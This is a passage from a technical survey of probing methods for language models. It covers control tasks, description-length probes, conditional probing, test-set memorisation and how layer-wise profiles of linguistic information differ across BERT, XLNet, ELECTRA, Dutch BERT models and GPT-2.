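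For syntax, Hewitt and Liang had the probe find the word on which each word depends. The control task randomly chose one rule for each distinct word, linking all its occurrences to themselves, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real links and 93.0% on the random ones, a selectivity of −0.7. A simpler bilinear probe, which compares two word vectors through a single matrix, was more selective (6.6) but found only 89.0% of the real links. The simpler probe evidently misses some information about syntax, so Hewitt and Liang accept that a researcher may prefer the larger one here.

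Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can reverse their order. The next table compares linear part-of-speech probes on ELMo's two contextual layers and on an untrained network that runs on ELMo's trained word vectors.

| Representation | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

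Layer 1 has higher accuracy, but layer 2 has higher selectivity. The reversal comes entirely from the random tags, on which layer 2 scores 6.0 points lower. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from layer 1, so a probe there can rely more on knowing each word's usual tag. This makes the small difference in accuracy hard to interpret, but it doesn't show that layer 2 represents parts of speech better, because a layer could gain selectivity just by making words harder to recognise.

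For dependencies, which layer has higher selectivity depends on the probe. Hewitt and Liang write that layer 2 is more selective with all their probes, but they report 6.7 at layer 1 and 6.2 at layer 2 for the bilinear probe. Selectivity is higher at layer 2 only with the probe that has a hidden layer, where it rises from −1.0 to 1.4.

The expected layer should be less vulnerable to this problem than a comparison of single layers. Every cumulative probe includes layer 0, so it can recognise the words even if the upper layers no longer identify them clearly. Control tasks for each of BERT's cumulative probes could test this, but Hewitt and Liang tested only ELMo.

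*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on a control task comes only from the probe. Its method, which uses prompts instead of a separate classifier, scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. Judged by this gap, called selectivity, it would have been the worst of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Hewitt and Liang's results also contradict the assumption. If success came from the probe alone, it should learn random tags equally well from any representation, but the same linear probe learned between 65.2% and 75.7% of them depending on the vectors it received.

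Researchers still use control tasks. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) built one for part-of-speech tags in the same way, and Barez and colleagues describe low selectivity as a sign that the probe may have exploited spurious features. The random labels have to match the shortcut a researcher suspects. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the suspected shortcut was a state's position in a model's step-by-step reasoning, because earlier states were more often successful. One control therefore shuffled the real labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers still did better on the real labels, so they had learned more than position.

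### Minimum description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring the effort a probe needs as well as its final accuracy. They imagine that Alice has a set of vectors with their labels, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice must send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If the vectors make the labels easy to predict, she can send them in very few bits. Without any prediction, she uses the uniform code, in which each of the $n$ labels takes $\log_2 K$ bits, where $K$ is the number of possible labels.

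In online coding, Alice and Bob agree in advance on a type of probe, its starting weights and its training procedure. Alice sends a first small block of labels with the uniform code. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to encode the next one, where a label to which the probe gives probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. With blocks that end at examples $t_1 < t_2 < \cdots < t_S = n$, the total is

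$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

where $\theta_i$ are the probe's weights after training on the first $t_i$ examples. Voita and Titov's first block is 0.1% of the data, and the total sent roughly doubles at each step. Alice never sends the weights, because Bob can reproduce them.

The invented example below has 1,000 labels of two kinds. Probes on both layers end up equally good, but the one on layer A learns faster.

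| Labels | Bits per label, layer A | Total, layer A | Bits per label, layer B | Total, layer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | 1.0 | 100 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 101 to 200 | 0.6 | 60 | 0.9 | 90 |
| 201 to 400 | 0.4 | 80 | 0.7 | 140 |
| 401 to 1,000 | 0.2 | 120 | 0.2 | 120 |
| All | | 360 | | 450 |

Dividing the 1,000 bits of the uniform code by these totals gives compression ratios of 2.8 and 2.2. A higher ratio means the labels are easier to learn from the vectors.

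In OntoNotes coreference, for example, each of the 207,830 training pairs has one of two possible labels, so the uniform code takes about 208 kilobits. With ELMo's layer 1, the online code takes 51 kilobits, a ratio of about 4. Part of this ratio comes from the label frequencies. If 78% of the pairs are negative, as in Ray Choudhury and Kalra's test set, a code based on the frequencies alone takes about 157 kilobits, a ratio of 1.3. The ratio is therefore more suitable for comparing layers on one task than for comparing tasks.

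Voita and Titov also used a variational code, in which Alice sends the probe's weights along with the labels. Weights that can vary without harming the predictions take fewer bits to send, and training removes unnecessary units from the probe. The table gives their results for seven edge-probing tasks on ELMo.

| Task | Accuracy, layers 1 and 2 | Online code in kilobits, layers 0, 1 and 2 | Variational code in kilobits, layers 1 and 2 | Online code, untrained layer 1 |
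|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.8, 97.5 | 462, 192, 216 | 209, 252 | 294 |
| Constituents | 86.4, 85.1 | 1149, 570, 680 | 603, 719 | 1081 |
| Dependencies | 94.0, 92.8 | 175, 74, 82 | 80, 94 | 106 |
| Entities | 95.0, 95.3 | 40, 27, 26 | 27, 30 | 35 |
| Semantic roles | 91.9, 90.2 | 381, 212, 245 | 228, 272 | 365 |
| Coreference | 92.9, 92.2 | 60, 51, 55 | 50.3, 56.8 | 65 |
| Relation classification | 75.2, 77.0 | 15.9, 8.8, 8.6 | 8.0, 8.4 | 11.8 |

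The online code ranks the two contextual layers in the same order as accuracy on every task. The variational code ranks layer 1 higher on every task, which reverses the order for entities and relations. Only the variational code supports Voita and Titov's conclusion that layer 2 is worse on all the tasks. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the online code usually gives much tighter estimates for neural networks. The evidence that the order changes is therefore weak.

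Description length separates the trained encoder from the untrained one more clearly for some tasks than for others. On constituents, the trained layer saves 579 kilobits compared with layer 0, and the untrained layer saves 68. On parts of speech, the trained layer saves 270 kilobits and the untrained layer saves 168, or 62% as much, which is close to the 68% it achieves of the trained layer's gain in accuracy. Voita and Titov report that context helps the untrained model less than half as much as the trained one. This holds for the online compression ratios but not for the bits saved, because the ratio exaggerates differences between short codes.

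The advantage of description length over accuracy is clearest when real labels are compared with random ones. In a part-of-speech experiment, a probe on layer 0 was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the description length was 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones. Accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of ten probe designs, but description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten. The ranking of layers 1 and 2 by accuracy also changed with the random seed, while their ranking by description length did not.

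On the same model and treebank, layer 2 scores better for parts of speech when measured by selectivity, but layer 1 scores better when measured by description length (96 kilobits compared with 115). The measures disagree because selectivity subtracts performance on random tags, not because they use different units. Subtracting the code length for the real tags from the code length for the random tags gives 419 kilobits at layer 1 and 602 at layer 2, so layer 2 again scores better. The best layer therefore depends on whether a researcher penalises a layer for making its words easy to recognise.

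In *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021) later applied online coding to every layer of BERT, ELECTRA and XLNet. They found that the layer with the best compression differs between the models.

### Why no layer can know more than the sentence

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, asked what it means for a vector to contain information about a label. They used mutual information, the amount by which knowing the vector $R$ reduces uncertainty about the label $T$:

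$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty before seeing the vector and $H(T \mid R)$ is what remains afterwards. The data-processing inequality, a standard theorem, states that computation cannot create information of this kind. For any function $f$,

$$I(T; f(R)) \le I(T; R)$$

BERT's vectors are a function of the sentence, so they cannot contain more information about a label than the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues assume that no two words in context receive exactly the same vector, which is plausible because there are far more possible vectors than sentences. If so, one could in principle recover the sentence from the vectors, so they should not contain less information either.

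The same reasoning applies from layer 1 on, where attention has brought in the rest of the sentence. Under the same assumption, each token's vector identifies the whole sentence, so layers 1 to 24 all contain the same amount of information about the label. A probe with unlimited capacity and data would do equally well on each, so differences in probe performance between them must reflect how easily a probe can extract the label. An expected layer of 9.47 for coreference cannot mean that the information first appears near layer 9.

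The argument also changes what counts as a good probe. A probe's cross-entropy, its average loss on held-out examples, can be split into two parts:

$$H_q(T \mid R) = H(T \mid R) + \mathrm{KL}$$

The second term is the probe's error and is never negative, so the best-performing probe gives the best estimate of the information, however large that probe is. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that there is no difference between a probe learning the task and a representation encoding it.

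They object to control tasks for the same reason. The best possible solution to a control task is a lookup table that returns the label each word had in training, or the most common label if the word is new. Choosing probes by selectivity therefore means choosing probes that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is part of knowing a language. The objection is sound if the aim is to measure total information. It is weaker if the aim is to find out how a probe reached its score, which cannot be learned from total information.

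They estimated what context adds by training deep probes on multilingual BERT in eleven languages and comparing them with probes on static fastText vectors. BERT did better on parts of speech in only five languages, by at most 8.8% of the initial uncertainty. It did better on dependency labels in all eleven, with the largest gain, 12.2%, in English.

These percentages make the contribution of context look small because they include the uncertainty that the word alone removes. In English, 1.00 bit of uncertainty about the dependency label remained with fastText and 0.45 bits with BERT, so BERT removed 55% of what fastText left. The six negative results for parts of speech should be impossible in theory, since one can recover the word from BERT's vector. Pimentel and colleagues attribute them to the difficulty of learning to do this from limited data. Ease of extraction evidently affects the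 estimates even with large probes, and the researchers recommend that future work define it more rigorously.

### Usable information and conditional probing

An encrypted message contains as much information about an enemy's plans as the original text, but it is useless to someone who cannot decrypt it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) therefore measures information relative to what an observer can compute. The observer may use only functions from a chosen family $\mathcal{V}$, such as all linear classifiers. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average loss that any member of the family can achieve:

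$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[r](y)\big], \qquad I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R)$$

If the family $\mathcal{V}$ contains every function, usable information is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, computation can create usable information, as decryption does. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a vector may contain much information about a label but little of it usable if the encoding is highly nonlinear.

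In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) use this theory to answer Pimentel and colleagues. They accept the inequality but deny that probing should estimate mutual information. A layer of BERT can be useful because it makes a label accessible to a simple classifier, even though the label was already implicit in the sentence. This argument justifies comparing layers, but each comparison holds only for the chosen family of classifiers. A linear probe and an edge probe may order the layers differently without either being wrong. Unlike description length, usable information also doesn't account for the number of examples a probe needs.

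Their second contribution is a better comparison with layer 0. Suppose a layer encodes only those parts of speech that the word doesn't determine, such as the fact that a particular "love" is a verb. A probe on this layer would do worse than one on layer 0, since most words have one usual tag, and subtracting the scores would suggest that the layer contains nothing new. Conditional probing avoids this by giving the probe both layers, joined end to end:

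$$\mathrm{Perf}\big([h^{(0)}; h^{(\ell)}]\big) - \mathrm{Perf}\big([h^{(0)}; \mathbf{0}]\big)$$

The second probe replaces layer $\ell$ with a vector of zeros. The difference between the two probes' results measures what layer $\ell$ adds to the word, so the layer's score doesn't fall if it omits information the word already provides.

They tested linear probes on ELMo and on RoBERTa-base, a 12-layer model similar to BERT. The table shows how many bits of uncertainty about the label remained for RoBERTa, so lower is better.

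| Task and input | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, one layer | 0.336 | 0.145 | 0.117 | 0.129 | 0.161 |
| Part of speech, with layer 0 added | 0.335 | 0.141 | 0.109 | 0.108 | 0.116 |
| Dependencies, one layer | 1.468 | 0.827 | 0.627 | 0.633 | 0.746 |
| Dependencies, with layer 0 added | 1.466 | 0.763 | 0.593 | 0.598 | 0.682 |

When the probe uses a single layer, part-of-speech information seems to fade after layer 4. When it also has layer 0, the results are almost flat from layer 3 to layer 11 and only slightly worse at layer 12. The upper layers gradually lose the information that word identity provides but keep what came from context. Adding layer 0 reduces the decline for dependencies but does not remove it, and it does not change the trends for entities and sentiment. In ELMo, the gap between the layers on parts of speech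 shrinks from 0.04 to 0.02 bits, but layer 1 stays ahead. Much of layer 1's apparent advantage therefore came from word identity, as Hewitt and Liang had suspected.

Judged by best layer alone, conditioning moves parts of speech from layer 4 to layer 8, above dependencies, which stay at layer 4. This change means little, because the part-of-speech results at the two layers differ by 0.001 bits. The order in which the gains appear across the layers hardly changes. In the published RoBERTa values, the average layer, weighted by gain with drops counted as zero, is 1.1 for parts of speech, 1.4 for dependencies and for entities, and 4.3 for sentiment. With layer 0 added, the averages are 1.2, 1.4, 1.5 and 4.4. Conditional probing thus changes how far up the layers part-of-speech information seems to remain accessible, but not where most of it becomes accessible.

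### Memorisation in the test sets

Even a well-designed probe can score high because its test set is poor. Ray Choudhury and Kalra examined 17 edge-probing datasets for spans that occur in both the training and test data. If "Google" is always labelled an organisation in the training data, a probe can label it correctly in the test data without any information about its context.

They removed the test examples that a probe could solve by such memorisation and compared the accuracy of trained and untrained encoders before and after. The table shows their results for the top layer of BERT-base and a probe with one hidden layer. Proto-role scores are F1. The scores before filtering are calculated from the published scores on the filtered data and the percentage drops.

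| Task | Solvable by memorisation | Trained, before and after | Untrained, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (OntoNotes) | 98% | 97.3, 83.0 | 79.9, 28.0 |
| Constituents | 45% | 79.0, 70.6 | 60.4, 49.0 |
| Dependencies (web text) | 38% | 86.4, 80.6 | 58.1, 42.4 |
| Entities (OntoNotes) | 71% | 89.3, 84.6 | 59.7, 38.5 |
| Semantic roles | 32% | 84.6, 80.3 | 59.8, 51.1 |
| Proto-roles (SPR1) | 5% | 82.3, 82.0 | 64.1, 63.7 |
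| Relation classification | 3% | 65.5, 65.0 | 26.1, 26.0 |

Filtering lowers both scores, but in the tasks with many repeated spans it lowers the untrained encoder's score much more. The gap between them widens from 17 to 55 points for parts of speech and from 30 to 46 for entities. It hardly changes for proto-roles and relations, where few examples are repeated. The untrained encoder's original scores therefore depended heavily on memorised words.

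The 98% for parts of speech is probably too high. Ray Choudhury and Kalra describe these examples as spans with only one label in the training data. If that were so, a probe on layer 0 could label nearly all of them correctly, but such probes scored only 88.1 with BERT-large and 91.3 with ELMo on the same dataset. The filter may also have removed ambiguous words whose correct tag appeared in training. The filtered scores cover only about 4,000 unusual examples out of 212,000.

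The main bias in the coreference data is that a large majority of pairs are negative. After Ray Choudhury and Kalra rebalanced the test set, the trained BERT scored 85.9 and the untrained one 73.1.

They argue from these results that description-length probes may be unnecessary for large datasets, because ordinary accuracy separates trained from untrained encoders once the biases are removed. But their untrained BERT already scored far below the trained encoder on the original data. All its weights were random, whereas Voita and Titov's untrained ELMo kept its trained word vectors. The filtered results don't show whether accuracy would also separate a trained encoder from this stronger baseline.

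Ray Choudhury and Kalra's theoretical objection is that the description length of a simple probe is roughly $\frac{p}{2}\log n$, where $p$ is the number of parameters and $n$ the number of examples. This would be the same for both encoders, so it could not help to distinguish them. However, the approximation holds only for simple probes and large $n$. Edge probes have hundreds of thousands of parameters, and relation classification has fewer than 7,000 training examples. Ray Choudhury and Kalra limit their criticism to large datasets.

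The study does not test the order of layers, because it probes only the top layer. Memorisation should affect the expected layer less than the raw scores. A probe that has memorised a span can already label it at layer 0, and the expected layer's calculation leaves out the layer 0 score. Such examples still reduce the gain left for higher layers, and a small total gain makes the expected layer unstable. Running the cumulative probes on filtered test sets would show whether memorisation changes the order.

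### Gains from one layer to the next

Kunz and Kuhlmann adapted conditional probing to compare neighbouring layers, replacing layer 0 with the previous layer. They also compared every layer with layer 0. They tested probes on usual and unusual part-of-speech tags, and on finding a word's syntactic parent (the word it depends on) and grandparent (the parent's parent), using 1,000 training sentences per language. The table shows the layer with the highest value of each measure, averaged over the seven BERT models.

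| Measure | Formula | Usual tags | Unusual tags | Parent | Grandparent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain over layer 0 | $\mathrm{Acc}(\ell) - \mathrm{Acc}(0)$ | 3.6 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.7 |
| The same, with layer 0 added | $\mathrm{Acc}([\ell; 0]) - \mathrm{Acc}(0)$ | 7.3 | 7.6 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Gain over the previous layer | $\mathrm{Acc}(\ell) - \mathrm{Acc}(\ell-1)$ | 2.3 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| The same, with the previous layer added | $\mathrm{Acc}([\ell; \ell-1]) - \mathrm{Acc}(\ell-1)$ | 2.1 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

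The first two measures show where a label is most accessible, and the other two show where it becomes more accessible. Kunz and Kuhlmann argue that the second kind fits the idea of a pipeline better, because we would locate a part-of-speech tagger at the step where it adds the tags, not at a later step where other programs can still read them.

These results also test one explanation for Hewitt and colleagues' finding that part-of-speech information stays accessible in higher layers, namely that those layers keep the unusual tags. If so, the unusual tags should peak later than the usual ones when the probe also has layer 0, but they peaked earlier in four of the seven models. Their higher average of 7.6 comes largely from Turkish, where the unusual tags peaked at layer 11 and the usual ones at layer 3.

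Kunz and Kuhlmann's measure and the cumulative scores can disagree when information disappears and returns. If layer 5 discards some information and layer 6 makes it accessible again, their measure counts a gain at layer 6, but the cumulative score doesn't, because a cumulative probe can still get the information from layer 4. They acknowledge that such fluctuations would weaken their results, since residual connections let information bypass layers. The cumulative design is therefore safer for finding where a label first becomes accessible. Both methods still find the largest gains in the first few layers.

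Kunz and Kuhlmann's measure changes the order of some tasks, since it reverses usual and unusual tags. Parents and grandparents have their largest gains at almost the same layer. The first three layers provide 67% of the total gain for parents and 61% for grandparents, which weakly fits the expected order. These figures are averages, and the individual models vary widely. For parents, the share from the first three layers ranges from 27% in the Hebrew model to 79% in the Czech one. The order reverses in the Hebrew model, where the share for grandparents is 51%. The models differ in training text and other details as well as in language, so Kunz and Kuhlmann do not attribute the variation to language.

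## Results on other models, languages and annotation schemes

The 2019 order of tasks came from two English models with the same training objective, and each task had only one set of labels. Later researchers changed the language, the labels, the objective and the type of probe. Coreference still comes late in the order in most of their results. The order of the other tasks is less stable, and the layer numbers vary between models.

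### Dutch and multilingual BERT

De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, repeated the layer-by-layer analysis on Dutch text. They compared BERTje, a BERT model trained only on Dutch, with multilingual BERT, which was trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages. Both models have 12 layers. The tasks were parts of speech, dependency labels, names and coreference. For every layer, they trained one probe on that layer alone and one cumulative probe. Their probes differ slightly from the original edge probe because they use a small recurrent network to combine the vectors of a span, and this network can learn from the order of the vectors.

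They concluded that both models follow roughly the same order as English BERT, with parts of speech first and coreference last. They judged this from charts of the mixing weights and the gains, without calculating expected layers or testing the order statistically. The evidence for names is thin, because accuracy varied only between 97.9% and 99.1%, and an expected layer based on such small gains would be unstable. Coreference accuracy varied more, from 63.0% to 72.9%, on data in which half of the pairs refer to the same thing.

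For parts of speech and dependencies, de Vries and colleagues used two corpora with equivalent labels, one of Wikipedia articles and one of newspaper text, and the mixing weights were almost the same. Genre therefore does not seem to determine the profile, at least for these two tasks. This matters because the 2019 study drew its tasks from different collections of text.

On every task, the mixing weights peaked at an earlier layer in multilingual BERT than in BERTje. BERTje's probes gave more weight to layer 0, except on coreference. De Vries and colleagues suggest that a word piece is more ambiguous when many languages share it, which makes multilingual BERT's embeddings less informative. They also suggest that multilingual BERT has to start turning its representations back into specific word pieces at an earlier layer because its vocabulary is large. Both explanations rely on the mixing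 weights, which also depend on the lengths of the vectors at each layer.

The researchers then examined part-of-speech tagging word by word, using 26 probes, one for each of the 13 layers in each model. All 26 probes were correct on the same 85% of the test words, so the analysis covers the other 1,720. For closed classes (small, fixed groups such as pronouns and determiners), the scores rose over about the first six layers and then held steady. Nouns and names reached high scores quickly, while verbs kept improving for longer. Adjectives and adverbs became harder to identify in the later layers. A single expected layer for parts of speech averages over these differences.

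The probes also made different mistakes at different layers, and total accuracy can stay the same while these mistakes change. For example, "Duitstalig" (German-speaking) is an adjective, but the BERTje probes tagged it as a name at layers 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9. They tagged it correctly at the layers before and after. De Vries and colleagues point out that the word has something in common with names, so BERTje may represent that similarity in its middle layers at the expense of the part of speech.

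In *Probe-Less Probing of BERT's Layer-Wise Linguistic Knowledge with Masked Word Prediction*, Aoyama and Schneider (2022) analysed how BERT's predictions of masked words change from layer to layer, without training a probe. They found much the same division of layers as the probing studies, but the layers with syntactic and semantic information varied with the class of the word. The pattern therefore cannot come only from classifiers trained on linguistic labels.

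### Semantic roles under different labelling schemes

"Semantic roles" is the name of a task, but linguists have several ways of labelling them. Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2020), in *A Matter of Framing*, tested whether the choice affects the layer profile. They used three schemes:

| Scheme | How it labels participants | Labels in the English data | Labels in the German data |
|---|---|---|---|
| PropBank | Numbers such as Arg0 and Arg1, whose exact meaning depends on the verb | 5 | 10 |
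| VerbNet | Roles with fixed definitions, such as Agent and Recipient, shared by all verbs | 23 | 29 |
| FrameNet | Roles specific to a type of situation, such as Buyer and Seller in a purchase | 189 | 300 |

The 2019 study used PropBank's semantic roles. Of the three schemes, PropBank is the most closely tied to syntax, FrameNet is the most concerned with meaning, and VerbNet lies in between, since it groups verbs by the grammatical patterns they allow.

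The English data contain about 23,900 participants, each labeled under all three schemes, so any difference between the profiles must come from the labels. The German data contain about 5,500, also labeled under all three. Kuznetsov and Gurevych used multilingual BERT and simplified the edge probe to a linear classifier on the first word piece of each word. They also gave the verb and the participant separate mixing weights. The original probe used the same weights for both, which can hide a difference between them.

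For participants, the probes relied on the same layers as a probe for dependency labels, whichever scheme supplied the roles. For verbs, the English PropBank probe also used these layers, but the VerbNet and FrameNet probes put more weight on the lower layers that other probes used to identify a word or its dictionary form. Kuznetsov and Gurevych explain that VerbNet and FrameNet assign roles according to the group a verb belongs to, so a probe has to recognise the verb. The VerbNet weights extended further up, towards the layers associated with syntax, which fits the fact that VerbNet groups verbs partly by their syntactic behaviour.

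FrameNet labels contain more meaning than PropBank labels, but predicting them required more information from the lower layers, where the identity of the verb is easiest to read. This goes against the idea that meaning is always found in higher layers.

Even the same scheme can give different results. In German, the weights for PropBank verbs looked like those for VerbNet and FrameNet rather than those for English PropBank. Kuznetsov and Gurevych attribute this to how the German corpus was made. It began with FrameNet labels, which its developers later converted to PropBank numbers. The numbers are therefore consistent within each FrameNet situation, so learning groups of verbs helps a probe predict them. This explanation is plausible, but the German and English data also differ in language and size, and the German probe was much less accurate, at 71% compared with 96%.

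The study also helps explain why the mixing weights for proto-roles were nearly uniform in the 2019 results. Kuznetsov and Gurevych trained a separate probe for each of eleven properties. The weights for the verb still did not clearly favor any layer, but for the participant, some properties had weights like those for semantic roles and dependencies. Most of these were properties of an agent, such as acting on purpose, that subjects of sentences also tend to have. A single set of weights for all properties and both spans would average out such differences.

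They conclude that proto-roles can be decoded from BERT after all. The squared errors ranged from 0.47 for whether a participant is sentient to 1.29 for whether it exists as a physical object. These errors are hard to interpret without knowing how well a constant guess would do, because a property that rarely varies is easy to predict. The evidence that different properties have different profiles is more informative.

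### How vector length distorts mixing weights

Mixing weights are misleading when some layers have much longer vectors than others. Suppose a network has vectors of length 2 at layer 0 and length 20 at layers 1 to 4, and the best mix for some task contains the same amount of every layer. The weights then have to compensate for the difference in length:

| Layer | Vector length | Weight | Contribution (length × weight) |
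|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.714 | 1.43 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.071 | 1.43 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.071 | 1.43 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.071 | 1.43 |
| 4 | 20 | 0.071 | 1.43 |

The centre of gravity is 0.071 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) ≈ 0.71. If all the vectors had the same length, each weight would be 0.2 and the centre of gravity would be 2. Every layer contributes equally, but the weights in the table suggest that the probe relies mostly on the embeddings.

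Fayyaz and colleagues found this problem in XLNet, a language model with a different training objective from BERT's. They measured the lengths of 500 tokens' vectors at every layer and found that those at layer 0 were far shorter than those at any other layer. In *A Cross-Task Analysis of Text Span Representations* (2020), Toshniwal, Shi and colleagues had concluded from mixing weights that XLNet relies heavily on its embeddings for coreference. According to Fayyaz and colleagues, the large weight on layer 0 may simply compensate for its short vectors.

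BERT's vectors have about the same length at every layer, so the centres of gravity from 2019 are less exposed to this error, though Fayyaz and colleagues warn that even small differences could affect them. One remedy is to rescale each layer's vectors to the same length before mixing. The expected layer is also better protected, because it is calculated from the probes' scores rather than their mixing weights, and a cumulative probe can learn whatever weights it needs to offset the lengths.

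### BERT, XLNet and ELECTRA

Fayyaz and colleagues avoided mixing weights by probing each layer separately and measuring how far the probe could compress the labels (minimum description length probing). They compared the 12-layer versions of three models: BERT, which learns to fill in masked tokens; XLNet, which predicts tokens in a random order and so also learns to use words on both sides; and ELECTRA, which learns to detect which tokens a second network has replaced.

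They calculated a new centre of gravity, with the compression ratio $c^{(\ell)}$ of each layer in place of its mixing weight:

$$\bar{E}_c[\ell] = \frac{\sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \ell \cdot c^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=0}^{L} c^{(\ell)}}$$

The table gives this value for three of their five tasks, calculated from the published ratios. The last column gives the average layer at which the labels became shorter to transmit. Like the expected layer, this average weights each layer by its gain over the previous one, but the gains are in bits, come from single-layer probes, and count as zero when negative. Each cell lists the values for BERT, XLNet and ELECTRA, in that order.

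| Task | Layer with the highest compression | Centre of gravity from compression | Average layer of the gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entities | 9, 4, 6 | 6.55, 6.02, 6.36 | 2.6, 1.7, 2.1 |
| Semantic roles | 7, 4, 7 | 6.32, 5.98, 6.36 | 2.6, 1.4, 2.3 |
| Coreference | 9, 9, 10 | 6.53, 6.14, 6.82 | 4.3, 2.4, 4.9 |

For dependencies, the centre of gravity is 6.52 in BERT and 6.11 in XLNet, and the average layer of the gains is 2.4 in BERT and 1.5 in XLNet.

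Fayyaz and colleagues conclude that linguistic information is concentrated in earlier layers in XLNet than in BERT, and in later layers in ELECTRA. The table supports this for XLNet, which has the lowest value of both averages on every task. The evidence for ELECTRA is mixed. Its coreference information peaks in a later layer than BERT's, with much higher compression (5.88 compared with 4.58), but both of its averages for entities are lower than BERT's. The two models' centres of gravity for semantic roles are almost identical.

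All the centres of gravity lie close to 6, the value for a 12-layer network in which every layer compresses the labels equally well. They are close to 6 because even layer 0 compresses the labels considerably. For coreference in BERT, the compression ratio is 2.74 at layer 0 and never exceeds 4.58, so all the layers have similar weights in the average. Small differences between the centres can therefore reflect large differences between the profiles. For example, XLNet compresses semantic roles best at layer 4 and BERT at layer 7, but their centres of gravity are only 0.34 apart.

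In BERT, the gains come at layer 4.3 on average for coreference and between layers 2.4 and 2.6 for dependencies, entities and semantic roles. XLNet and ELECTRA show the same contrast. These results support the 2019 finding that coreference comes late, but they do not support a fixed order among the other three tasks, whose averages are too close together. They also support the finding that gains start early, since layer 1 saved more bits than any later layer on all four tasks in each model.

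When the probe could mix all the layers, its coreference F1 was about the same with XLNet (91.3) as with BERT (91.2), so XLNet's earlier profile does not mean that it contains less information overall. ELECTRA reached 92.9 and also had the highest scores on the other four tasks.

Fayyaz and colleagues attribute the differences to the training objectives. BERT and XLNet are trained to recover specific tokens at the top of the network, which may make more general information harder to extract there. ELECTRA is trained to detect whether a token fits its context, which requires such information through the last layer. This could explain why probes still do well on ELECTRA's upper layers, but it doesn't explain why XLNet peaks earlier than BERT, since both recover tokens. XLNet also differs from BERT in its attention mechanism, so a firmer test would train the same network several times and change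 only the objective.

The researchers also trained all three models further on MNLI, a task in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. This moved most centres of gravity to lower layers, because the top layers lost linguistic information. XLNet changed the most. For dependencies, the compression at its top layer fell from 7.26 to 3.08, compared with a fall from 11.06 to 9.76 in BERT. A layer profile therefore describes a model at one stage of its training and may not hold after the model is adapted to a new task.

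### How BERT and GPT-2 build a syntax tree

The expected layer can also show when different parts of one sentence become readable. *Derivational Probing* combined it with a probe for whole syntax trees. The probe learns a matrix $B$ that maps the mixed vectors $m_i$ and $m_j$ of two words into a new space. Training adjusts $B$ until the distance between the words matches the number of grammatical links between them, $\Delta_{ij}$:

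$$\lVert B m_i - B m_j \rVert_2 \approx \Delta_{ij}$$

In "The concert caused a major stir", "concert" depends directly on "caused", so their distance should be 1. "The" depends on "concert", so its distance from "caused" should be 2. An algorithm then connects all the words into the tree with the smallest total distance, and the researchers compare this tree with a reference tree.

The study divided each tree into two parts. The large-scale structure consists of the links between the main verb and the words that directly depend on it, here "concert" and "stir". The small-scale structure consists of the links within each phrase, such as those in "a major stir". The researchers calculated a separate expected layer for each part, using 50,000 simple sentences from Wikipedia. The reference trees came from an automatic parser, so they contain some errors that human annotators would probably have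 avoided.

In BERT-base and BERT-large, the large-scale structure had the highest expected layer in all four types of sentence. BERT therefore seems to work from the bottom up, with phrases becoming readable in earlier layers than their connections to the verb. GPT-2 small and medium, which read from left to right, showed no such order, and their expected layers for the two kinds of structure were close together.

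Distance between words could also explain BERT's result. Links to the main verb often cross several words, such as the link from "caused" to "stir", while links within a phrase tend to be short. Jawahar and colleagues had found that agreement between a subject and its verb improves most in the middle layers when other nouns stand between them. Comparing large-scale and small-scale links of the same length could separate the two explanations.

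The contrast with GPT-2 also needs careful interpretation because GPT-2 reads from left to right. Its vector for "The" cannot contain information about "concert", the later noun that "The" depends on. *Derivational Probing* acknowledges that its method cannot follow how a left-to-right model builds structure word by word. The contrast may reflect a different order of processing in GPT-2, or only a difference in the information its vectors contain at each position.

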